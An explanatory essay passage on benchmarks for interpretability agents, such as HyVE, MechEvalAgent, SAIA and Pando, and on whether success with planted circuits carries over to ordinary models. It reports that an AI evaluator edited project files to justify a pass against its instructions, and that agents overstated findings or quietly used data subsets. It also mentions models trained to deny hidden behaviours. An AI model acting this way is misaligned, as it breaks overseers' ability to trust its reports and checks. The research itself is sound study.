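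The resulting networks look more natural than Tracr's. In the running-fraction network, the distribution of weights in the first MLP is much closer to that of an ordinarily trained network than to Tracr's. A program that searches for circuits also behaves more like it does on ordinary networks when it is run on the new networks than when it is run on Tracr's. Still, *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) describes the new networks only as claimed to be more realistic than Tracr's. The new networks are very small, and each performs one task.

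The training may have made these networks unusual in other ways. Gupta and colleagues trained them to perfect scores, which may be why their gradients were very small, and some gradient-based methods for finding circuits did badly. In Pando, by contrast, the gradient-based tools were the ones that helped. Which tool looks best may therefore depend on how researchers construct the test model.

Gupta and colleagues also acknowledge that the known circuits may not be entirely correct, because setting a component's output to zero sometimes affects the result even when the component is outside the circuit. Many researchers, however, consider this kind of test unreliable. The effect may occur because the strictness loss lets a component outside the circuit add the same constant to every output. Swapping the component's activation between inputs leaves the constant in place, but setting the activation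 to zero removes it.

### Five tags and a written role

In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues turned these networks into a test for agents, AgenticInterpBench. They left out the two based on the IOI circuit, since an agent might remember it, and kept 84 circuits with 163 components in total, about two per circuit on average and ten at most. For each component, they traced the network back to its program, wrote a short description of its role and chose one of five tags.

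| Tag | Kind of component | What it does | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mapper | MLP | Changes the value at each position separately | 72 |
| Combiner | MLP | Merges two or more earlier signals | 33 |
| Indicator | MLP | Detects a property and gives a yes-or-no signal | 15 |
| Aggregator | Attention | Summarises several positions, for example as a count | 32 |
| Router | Attention | Copies content from one position to another | 11 |

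An agent receives the network, the list of components in the circuit and five examples of inputs and outputs. It has to tag each component, describe its role in writing, and describe the whole task. In the running-fraction network, the MLP is an indicator and the attention head is an aggregator.

Code can grade the tags. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each grade the written roles as wrong, partly right or right, and the task descriptions as wrong or right. Khan and colleagues keep the lower of the two grades, so neither judge can raise a score on its own. They then rescale the grades for written roles to a range of 0 to 1.

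To check the judges, two people graded a sample of 68 written roles and 40 task descriptions. The people's lower grades agreed with the judges' lower grades at 0.76 for roles and 0.80 for tasks, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

### The observe, hypothesise, validate loop

The agent, HyVE (short for Hypothesize, Validate, Explain), studies one component at a time. Khan and colleagues describe its work on the MLP in the running-fraction network, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the backbone:

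1. **Observe.** HyVE writes a plan and code to record the component's activity. It finds that the MLP's outputs for "x" and for other letters are about 2.65 apart, while the outputs for different other letters are only 0.04 to 0.07 apart.
2. **Hypothesise.** It proposes that the MLP detects whether the current letter is "x".
3. **Validate.** It replaces the MLP's output for an "x" with the output for a "c", and then does the reverse. The network's answers change almost exactly as if the letters had changed, with effects of 0.97 and 0.99 on a scale where 1 is a complete switch.

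If the test refutes the hypothesis, HyVE proposes another, up to a limit of three. Each stage that requires running code allows five attempts. HyVE's instructions are to treat an ambiguous result as a refutation. HyVE doesn't see the five tags until it has finished studying all the components, so they can't influence its hypotheses.

HyVE designs its own test and decides whether its hypothesis passed, whereas SAIA's check uses a separate prompt writer and a fixed threshold. HyVE is therefore freer to choose a suitable experiment, but it can also choose one that its hypothesis will pass easily.

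### How well the answers matched

| Backbone | Correct tags | Written roles | Correct task descriptions | Cost of the full run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.75 | $148 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.83 | $34 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.63 | $77 |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.25 | Self-hosted |

Tag accuracy ranges from 0.67 to 0.79 across the four backbones. Always answering "mapper", the most common tag, would score 0.44 (72 of 163), so all four seem to do much better than guessing.

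However, a component's type partly predicts its tag. Only attention heads can move information between positions, and in this benchmark every head is an aggregator or a router. A rule that tags every MLP "mapper" and every head "aggregator" would get 104 of the 163 components right, or 0.64. Qwen gets only about five more right than that rule, and Claude about 25 more. HyVE isn't given the tag frequencies, so it couldn't have worked out the rule in advance. But a tag accuracy of 0.67 is weak evidence that an agent has understood the components, and Qwen's score of 0.25 for written roles is probably a better measure of its understanding.

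The task descriptions have a similar weakness. HyVE's instructions are to use the examples as well as the mechanism, and to follow the examples if the two conflict. An agent could work out many of these tasks from the five examples without studying the network. A control agent given only the examples would show how much of the 0.83 comes from them.

The written roles are harder to guess, but the answer key has another limit when used to grade them. HyVE described the attention head in the running-fraction network as attending more strongly to positions with an "x". Khan and colleagues count this as partly wrong because the program averages all positions equally. But the training fixes only the head's output, so the trained head might produce the right fraction with a different attention pattern. In that case, HyVE's description could be accurate. Checking the head's attention pattern would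 settle this.

Even so, this answer key is more reliable than one based on a published circuit. When Khan and colleagues ran HyVE on an arithmetic circuit in Llama-3-8B, an ordinary trained model, they first had to work out the reference roles by hand.

### Where the loop fails

To see where HyVE went wrong, Khan and colleagues examined its work on 17 components. They used a scale from 0 to 2 to grade how well its hypotheses fitted the observations and how directly its planned experiments tested those hypotheses. For the whole benchmark, they also counted how often the agent's code ran without an error.

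| Backbone | Hypothesis fits the observations | Plan tests the hypothesis | Code runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.94 | 1.71 | 52% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.94 | 1.41 | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.94 | 1.24 | 93% |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 1.41 | 0.71 | 62% |

The hypotheses nearly always followed from the observations, except with Qwen. Most of the problems came later, in planning and running the tests. GPT-5.4 planned the best tests but often couldn't run them. Claude's code nearly always ran, though its tests were often incomplete. The grades for the plans are rough because there are only 17 components and the two graders often disagreed.

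A typical incomplete test involves the attention head in the running-fraction network. HyVE hypothesized that the head reads the marks for "x" from earlier positions and turns them into a fraction. To test this, HyVE planned to replace the head's output with its average value and see whether the network's answers got worse. Worse answers would show that the network needs the head but not what the head does, because the answers would also get worse if the head calculated the fraction in some other way or supplied only part of it.

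In another network, which detects spam words, HyVE proposed that an MLP combines information from earlier words, but its test didn't cover that part of the hypothesis. An MLP can't read other positions directly, and this one actually checked each word against a list.

The agents often made ordinary coding errors, such as using arrays of the wrong shape, calling helper functions incorrectly or not accounting for the start marker that the network adds before the first letter. They get five attempts per stage, and at GPT-5.4's success rate, all five would fail less than 3% of the time if failures were independent. Yet GPT-5.4 left more components without a supported hypothesis than Claude or Gemini did, which Khan and colleagues attribute to failed code. GPT-5.4 probably repeats the same mistake or needs several successful runs to complete a test.

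### Right answers without a test

Khan and colleagues also ran the benchmark without the observation stage, and then without the validation stage.

| Backbone | Roles: full loop | Roles: no observation | Roles: no validation | Tasks: full loop | Tasks: no observation | Tasks: no validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.65 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.69 |
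| GPT-5.4 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.24 |

Both stages seem to help Claude and Gemini. For GPT-5.4 and Qwen, most of the differences are small enough to be due to chance. When the researchers repeated the full loop on a smaller set of tasks, task accuracy typically varied by up to about five percentage points between runs.

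The scores without validation are surprisingly high. When Claude never tests a hypothesis, its score for written roles falls only from 0.58 to 0.51. So most of its score comes from good first guesses, and a grader who saw only the final answers would struggle to tell an agent that tests its guesses from one that doesn't.

An agent that chooses its own procedure may skip the causal test. Khan and colleagues gave 31 of the tasks to Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent running Claude Sonnet 4.6, with the same information as HyVE but no prescribed steps. It ran a causal intervention on only 15 of them. On 12 others it just observed the network's activity, and on the remaining four it worked out the task from the examples without loading the network.

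Claude Code still described the tasks as accurately as HyVE (both scored 0.767), but HyVE did better on tags and written roles. Task accuracy alone would not have revealed Claude Code's shortcuts. They would matter much more on a less familiar network, where the first guess is more likely to be wrong.

### Grading the research process

An agent's report may not match what the agent did, so reading it may not show whether the agent tested its claims. In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) built MechEvalAgent, an evaluator that also runs the code. It uses a checklist of yes-or-no questions to check whether the conclusions follow from the results, whether a fresh run gives the same numbers, and whether the findings carry over to new data or another model.

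They tried it on 30 interpretability projects: ten in which an agent replicated published work, ten in which an agent investigated an open question, and ten by people. Several of the agents' reports claimed more than their experiments supported:

- In a replication of the IOI study, the agent concluded that its results strongly supported the published hypothesis. But the circuit alone retained −4.2% of the model's preference for the correct name, which means that it leaned slightly towards the wrong one. Bai and colleagues suspect that the agent remembered the published conclusion.
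- In a study of how models handle unanswerable questions, the agent claimed that its circuit was important. Disabling the circuit had only 0.73 times the effect of disabling random components.
- In a replication of a study on acronyms, the agent calculated its main result from the first 20 examples without mentioning this. The evaluator used the full dataset and got 0.72 instead of 0.66.

The IOI case shows a problem with grading an agent's answer against a published account. An agent could get a high mark by repeating the account from memory, even if its own experiment contradicted it.

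MechEvalAgent agreed with human experts on more than 80% of the checklist items. It found 67 of the 87 failures that the experts identified and 51 that they didn't. When the researchers prevented it from running or seeing the code, agreement fell to about 45% on average, below the 50% expected from random guessing on yes-or-no questions. This was partly because it marked too many items as failed.

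The 51 extra problems probably overstate the evaluator's advantage, because Bai and colleagues ran it three times on each project and counted a failure if any run reported one, whereas only one expert reviewed each project. The three experts also co-wrote the study. The evaluator has faults like those it is supposed to catch. In early runs it sometimes edited a project's files to justify a pass, although its instructions forbade this, and Bai and colleagues had to restrict its access to them.

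Networks with planted circuits could make some of this grading more reliable. Each network in AgenticInterpBench has a matching program, so if an agent runs an interchange intervention on a component of the circuit, a grader can run the same intervention on the program and compare the results. This would catch faulty code without relying on another language model's judgement. A grader could then count a component as explained only if the agent's description of its role is right and the agent ran a working experiment that could have proved that description wrong.

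## Judging what success on planted models says about ordinary trained models

An engineer with an ordinary pedestrian detector has no record of its dependencies to check an agent's report against. She may know how often the agent was right on models with planted dependencies, and want to apply that rate to her detector. That is reasonable only if her detector resembles those models in whatever affects the agent's success.

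Suppose dependencies come in several kinds. Let wₖ be the share of dependencies in ordinary models that are of kind k, and sₖ the agent's success rate on that kind. Then

success rate on ordinary models = Σ wₖ × sₖ.

A benchmark estimates sₖ only for the kinds of dependency that its makers planted. Its average weights each kind by how often they planted it (nearly half of SAIA's test models are demographic, for example), and nobody knows the right weights for ordinary models. For kinds that nobody planted, the agent's success rate could be anything from 0% to 100%. If an agent finds 80% of planted dependencies, and half of the dependencies in ordinary models are of kinds that nobody planted, its success rate on ordinary models could be anywhere from 40% to 90%.

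### Few, strong and easy to name

Each detector in SAIA's main set has one planted dependency, which Li and colleagues can state in a phrase such as "red buses". An ordinary detector could have dozens, because training reinforces any cue that reduces errors. These cues may also overlap. A network that recognises teachers might respond to whiteboards, desks and rows of children, so replacing only the whiteboard would barely change its score. The most similar planted models are the five that accept either of two attributes. SAIA did worst on these, finding both attributes only once. If overlapping cues are common in trained networks, SAIA's average on single-attribute models will overstate how well it works on those networks.

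A network may learn cues that have no short name, such as a texture that people can't describe or a particular mixture of colour and outline. SAIA's test models exclude such cues because their makers had to write each attribute as a text prompt or take it from a face classifier's categories. People also chose the attributes, and a language model trained on human writing will tend to generate the same ones.

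The planted effect is also unusually uniform. A missing attribute multiplies the score by 1 − α in every picture, so one clean edit shows the size of the effect in all of them. In a trained network, the colour of a bus might matter a lot when a tree hides half of it and not at all when the view is clear. An agent that generalises from two edits would do well on SAIA's benchmark but could be wrong about an ordinary detector.

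### Behaviour and mechanism

The dependency in SAIA's models is in a rule joining two detectors, so SAIA's successes show that it can recover a pattern of behaviour, but not that it can work out how a network produces it. Barez and colleagues use the term "interpretability gap" for the difference between what models do and what people understand about how they do it. A tool that only describes behaviour doesn't close this gap, however accurate its descriptions are.

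Putting the rule into a network's weights doesn't by itself make the test measure whether an agent understands the network's mechanism. Zhong and colleagues trained decision rules into Gemma-2-2B, but they don't claim that the model stores a rule as an explicit decision tree. An agent could get a perfect score on Pando without anyone knowing which layers compute the answer.

Two mechanisms can produce the same behaviour on familiar inputs and different behaviour elsewhere. Suppose a pedestrian detector gives higher scores to people on crosswalks. It might treat white stripes as direct evidence of a person, or it might use the stripes to estimate distance and then detect people of the right size. On ordinary streets, the two versions could give nearly the same scores. In an empty car park with painted stripes, the first might report a person who isn't there. An agent that has established only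 that the detector relies on crosswalks can't predict whether it will make this mistake, although the agent could find out by testing such a picture.

### When failure is more informative than success

Zhong and colleagues accept that their planted rules are unrealistic. Each rule uses at most four fields, and every field appears by name in the input, whereas in an ordinary model the relevant features might be only implied by the text or distributed across it. They argue that negative results are still informative, because a tool that can't help in the easy setting is unlikely to solve the harder problem. But they say that a good result on Pando doesn't guarantee one on harder tasks.

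As an invented example, suppose a new tool has a 30% chance of being useful on ordinary models, and a tool that isn't useful there would still pass the planted test 60% of the time. The table gives the chance that the tool is useful given its test result, under two assumptions about how often a useful tool passes.

| Result on planted models | Useful tools pass 95% of the time | Useful tools pass 70% of the time |
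|---|---|---|
| Pass | 40% | 33% |
| Fail | 5% | 24% |

If useful tools nearly always pass on planted models, a failure almost rules a tool out, while a pass makes it only modestly more likely that the tool will work on ordinary trained models. But a failure is weak evidence against a tool if useful tools often fail for reasons peculiar to planted models. The argument for rejecting tools that fail therefore depends on planted models being easier in every way that matters to the tool.

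Planted models may be harder to audit than ordinary trained models in several ways. Sheshadri and colleagues trained the AuditBench models to deny their hidden behaviours, whereas an ordinary model may answer a direct question honestly. Thirty of SAIA's detectors reverse a stereotype, but a network trained on real photographs is more likely to follow one, and the backbone model's own associations would then help the agent. Agents in Pando receive ten random inputs and can't choose any of their own, while someone auditing an ordinary model could test thousands. A model is also impossible to solve if the planting failed, which isn't the agent's fault.

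These disadvantages don't cancel the advantages of a short, strong rule, because the two affect different tools and agents. For example, the ban on choosing inputs hurts an agent that is good at experiments but not one that only reads gradients.

### How realistic the planted language models are

Fine-tuning can also change a model in ways its makers didn't intend. Wang and colleagues argue that a test model should show the planted behaviour, keep the original model's knowledge and conversational ability, and have written reasoning and activations that look natural. They reviewed 11 earlier projects that planted behaviours in language models. All 11 measured the planted behaviour, but none fully measured general chat ability, and only one fully measured whether the activations looked natural.

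In a check of the written reasoning, a test model and the original model answered the same school mathematics problems, and a language model guessed which of the two had written each solution. If the test model's reasoning is natural, these guesses should be right about half the time.

Wang and colleagues applied their checks to 80 of Pando's car models, all trained without explanations. The models scored 85.7% of the original Gemma's level on a chat benchmark and 46.7% on the naturalness of their reasoning. They then trained new models on the same rules with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The new models were significantly closer to the original on both measures and on general knowledge.

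The damage seems to matter for at least one interpretability tool. When Wang and colleagues ran nine tools on the old and new models, the logit lens improved most on the models whose knowledge and chat ability had recovered most. Changes in the quality-check results explained an extra 25% of the variation in that improvement. They found a similar pattern in 19 small models from *The Model Organism Lottery*, where success with the logit lens correlated with general knowledge at 0.76.

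This weakens one of Pando's negative results, because damage from training may be part of the reason the logit lens gave no reliable gain there. But the correlation doesn't show that the logit lens would beat the ten examples alone on better-made models. Some of the unnatural behaviour was also deliberate. Zhong and colleagues wanted a group of models that wouldn't explain their decisions, so they trained them to answer with a single word.

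Fine-tuning can also make a planted behaviour too easy to find. Wang and colleagues describe work by Minder and colleagues, who found that narrow fine-tuning leaves readable traces in a model's activations. To find them, researchers run the original and fine-tuned models on unrelated web text, subtract one set of activations from the other and translate the difference into words. If the traces are strong, the words indicate the subject of the fine-tuning. An agent with access to both models could then identify the planted behaviour without seeing it. The agent would have no such narrow difference to read in an ordinary model that learned a dependency during general training.

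The strength of the traces depends on how researchers train the model. On a scale where 100% means no detectable trace, models trained on synthetic documents with a quirk about baking cakes scored about 75% to 78%. Wang and colleagues' own test models scored at least 98.9% when trained without extra chat data. Minder and colleagues recommend mixing ordinary conversations into the training data to hide the traces. In all six comparisons by Wang and colleagues, adding conversations made the models' written reasoning less natural, because the models copied the conversations' style, such as their bullet points.

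Wang and colleagues' results don't support a simple rule for correcting for unrealistic models, such as assuming that damaged models make agents look worse than they are. The researchers planted three biases in versions of Llama-3.1-8B that answer medical questions: diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis in women, recommending aggressive treatment for young patients and choosing low doses for Asian patients. An auditing agent examined 163 of these models. Among models with the racial bias, those with better medical accuracy revealed more about the bias through a tool that translates activations into words (a correlation of 0.49), but among models with the gender bias, those with better chat quality revealed less (−0.40). The researchers acknowledge that these are only correlations and add that makers could optimise for the quality checks without making their models more realistic.

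Their own remedy is to blend the fine-tuned model with the original:

blended weights = (1 − q) × original weights + q × fine-tuned weights.

In one model with the age bias, the planted behaviour was about as frequent at q = 0.8 as at q = 1, but at 0.6 its frequency fell below the researchers' minimum. Lower values of q also brought the model's medical accuracy closer to the original's. Researchers could also use q in a similar way to α in SAIA's detectors, lowering it in steps to find out how weak a behaviour has to be before an agent misses it.

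### SAIA on CLIP and YOLOv8

Running the agent on ordinary models is a more direct check. Li and colleagues ran SAIA on CLIP and YOLOv8, and it reported, for example, that CLIP relies on traditional laboratories to recognise scientists. They generated pictures with and without each reported attribute, then collected real photographs of both kinds. The table gives the average scores.

| Model and object | Generated, with / without | Difference | Real, with / without | Difference |
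|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, teacher | 0.22 / 0.17 | 0.05 | 0.25 / 0.23 | 0.02 |
| CLIP, scientist | 0.22 / 0.16 | 0.06 | 0.21 / 0.17 | 0.04 |
| CLIP, wine glass | 0.27 / 0.21 | 0.06 | 0.21 / 0.20 | 0.01 |
| YOLOv8, cyclist | 0.35 / 0.32 | 0.03 | 0.18 / 0.03 | 0.15 |
| YOLOv8, pedestrian | 0.54 / 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.49 / 0.07 | 0.42 |

All ten differences have the expected sign, and Li and colleagues call the results on real photographs strong support for SAIA's explanations. But the sizes of the differences change a lot, shrinking for all three CLIP concepts, to as little as 0.01 for wine glasses, and widening for both YOLOv8 objects. The paper doesn't report how many pictures went into these averages or their margins of error, so the smallest differences could be due to chance.

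The researchers selected the real photographs by attribute and didn't edit them, so the groups may differ in other ways. People on crosswalks are often close to the camera and in full view, while people elsewhere in a street may be far away or behind parked cars. Generated pictures may show the person large and clear in any setting. This could explain why the score for pedestrians without a crosswalk is 0.33 in generated pictures but only 0.07 in photographs. The score for cyclists at the "wrong" angle falls even further, from 0.32 to 0.03.

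For CLIP, the generated pictures may have exaggerated the effect. A generator might draw a teacher in a classroom with all the typical details of a teacher, but leave those details out when it draws a teacher in a park. The park picture would then be a weaker match for the word "teacher", even apart from the background.

Editing the real photographs would help distinguish between most of these explanations. The researchers could replace the crosswalk in each street scene with plain asphalt, leave the pedestrian unchanged, and compare the scores before and after the edit. They could do this with SAIA's existing editing tool.

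For a rough comparison with the planted models, YOLOv8's equivalent of α is 1 minus the ratio of its lower score to its higher one. This gives 0.09 for cyclists and 0.39 for pedestrians on generated pictures, and 0.83 and 0.86 on real photographs. Li and colleagues tested SAIA on planted models only at α values of 0.5 and 0.9, so they did not measure its reliability on effects as weak as those YOLOv8 showed on generated pictures. The same calculation would mean little for CLIP, whose similarity scores have no natural zero.

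### HyVE on an addition circuit

Khan and colleagues ran a similar test of HyVE, the agent that explains components of a circuit, on an ordinary language model. They used the circuit with which Llama-3-8B adds three numbers. It was published after the stated training cut-offs of the three backbone models, so they were unlikely to have seen it in training.

To work out the reference roles of ten components, they disabled each one or replaced its output while the model worked on 99 sums it normally gets right. One attention head carries the first number to the end of the prompt, and disabling it cuts accuracy from 100% to 19%. Another head is a backup for the third number. Disabling it alone lowers accuracy only to 98%, but disabling it when the main head for that number is already off lowers accuracy from 75% to 41%.

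The researchers deliberately kept four components that look important but aren't. The best example is the MLP in the last layer. Its logit-lens output ranks the correct answer in the top five for 57% of the sums, more than for either of the other two MLPs in the set, but accuracy falls only to 99% without it.

Three people graded HyVE's descriptions of the ten components. In the last column, a partly right answer counts as half, which puts the results on the same scale as the scores for planted circuits.

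| Backbone | Score on planted circuits | Right | Partly right | Wrong | Score on the Llama circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.58 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 0.90 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.46 | 6 | 3 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.59 | 1 | 2 | 7 | 0.20 |

Gemini narrowly led in describing components of planted circuits but came last by a wide margin on the Llama circuit. Khan and colleagues report that it often took a component's attention pattern or logit-lens output as proof that the component affects the answer. Barez and colleagues give a related warning about an older line of research that catalogued the information in networks' activations, which is that the presence of information doesn't by itself show that the network uses it.

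The planted circuits give an agent less opportunity to make this mistake. HyVE receives only the components that belong to the circuit, and researchers trained the network so that those components perform the computation. An agent that assumes every component matters will therefore usually be right. In the Llama test, by contrast, four of the ten components contribute little or nothing, and two others are backups whose importance is hard to see while the main head is working.

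Claude handled one of the backup heads well. It first proposed that the head was the main route for the third number and predicted that accuracy would drop sharply without it. Accuracy didn't drop, so HyVE rejected the hypothesis. Claude then proposed that the head was a backup and confirmed this by disabling it together with two other heads.

Claude and GPT-5.4 both scored higher on the ordinary model than on the planted circuits, which is evidence against the assumption that planted models are always easier. Addition is familiar, and a head that attends mainly to the third number is easy to describe. But the comparison is rough because people graded one set of answers and language models graded the other. The ten components also come from a single circuit, so one repeated mistake can affect several answers. These results are too limited to rank the backbones in general, but they show that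 a narrow lead on planted circuits is a poor reason to choose a backbone for an ordinary model.

### Comparing agents with an expert

Researchers can also test an agent without planting anything, by comparing its choices with an expert's. *SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) does this on Gemma-2-9B, using sparse autoencoders with 131,072 features each. The agent receives a concept, such as Portuguese text or job adverts, and must find the single feature that best represents it. It writes its own test texts, sees which features respond to them and submits one. Each of the 20 concepts has a reference feature, hidden from the agent, that comes from a public collection or a standard expert search.

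They score each submitted feature in three ways:

- **Rank** measures how strongly the feature responds to the concept compared with all the other features. The reference feature scores 100.
- **Activation** measures how well the feature separates texts that contain the concept from texts that don't, including misleading ones such as an English paragraph about Portuguese. Perfect separation scores 100 and chance scores 0.
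- **Steering** measures whether the feature can change what the model writes.

For the steering score, the researchers add the feature's direction to the model's activations while it answers a prompt. GPT-4o then rates how strongly the concept appears in the answer, from 0 to 4. With T for the average rating,

steering = 100 × max(0, (T with the feature − the higher of T unmodified and T with a random direction) / 4).

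Ten agents took the test, and a different one led on each measure.

| Measure | Expert reference | Best agent |
|---|---|---|
| Rank | 100.00 | 75.35 (Claude Opus 5) |
| Activation | 98.92 | 92.91 (Kimi K3) |
| Steering | 57.75 | 31.47 (Grok 4.6) |

The best agents come close to the expert at telling a concept apart from similar texts, but reach only about half the expert's score on steering. A feature may respond reliably to Portuguese in the input but have little effect on the language the model answers in. An agent that picks features only by how they respond can't tell which ones also affect the output. The agents couldn't try steering during their search, which partly explains the low score.

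Agents also misread their own experiments. When searching for a Portuguese feature, Claude Opus 5 sensibly wrote the same kind of sentence in Portuguese, Spanish and English, but then submitted a feature that responded more strongly to the English sentence (4.50) than to the Portuguese one (3.81). It did much better on another task, where its candidate for the concept "cat" scored 32.92 on sentences about real cats but 44.00 on the phrase "Copycat killer". It concluded that the feature detects the letters "cat" and rejected it.

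The comparison with an expert also has weaknesses. The reference feature is a good choice, but it is not known to be the right answer. For Portuguese, GPT-5.6 Sol submitted a different feature that scored 88.8 on steering, compared with 85.0 for the reference. The researchers also adjusted the steering strength for each alternative feature but kept it fixed for the reference, which could account for some of the difference.

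Tan and colleagues' test covers only concepts that people named in advance and for which a suitable feature already existed, so it shares some of the selection problems of planted models. But nobody put these features into Gemma, so an agent can't benefit from the traces of narrow fine-tuning. The test uses a more natural model than planted-model tests do, though its correct answers are less certain. Doing well on both kinds of test is better evidence for an agent than doing well on either alone.

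### Stating a claim no wider than its test

A researcher or auditor can keep a claim within its evidence by working through these steps:

1. Say what the agent recovered: an attribute that affects the output, a rule for combining attributes, or the role of an internal component. A test that grades only predictions supports a claim about behaviour.
2. Describe the test models, including the kinds of dependency, how many each model has, how strong they are and how researchers put them there. For a language model, add how much the training changed its other abilities.
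3. Describe the agent and its help. This includes the backbone, the tools, the number of guesses and any hint that there is something to find.
4. Report the result beside its controls, such as the same agent without the tool and the same models with nothing planted. If there are no such controls, say so.
5. Check some of the agent's conclusions on ordinary models by changing one thing at a time in new inputs. Report the size of each effect with a margin of error, and include the conclusions that failed.
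6. Write the claim with these limits in it, and extend it to other kinds of model or dependency only as a hypothesis.

Stated this way, SAIA's main result covers 130 assembled detectors, each with one planted attribute at α = 0.5 or 0.9. On these detectors, SAIA with Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote descriptions that predicted scores on generated pictures better than those of three agents or labellers that didn't revise their conclusions. The claim that SAIA finds the biases of vision models would require a known success rate on ordinary detectors, which nobody has measured.
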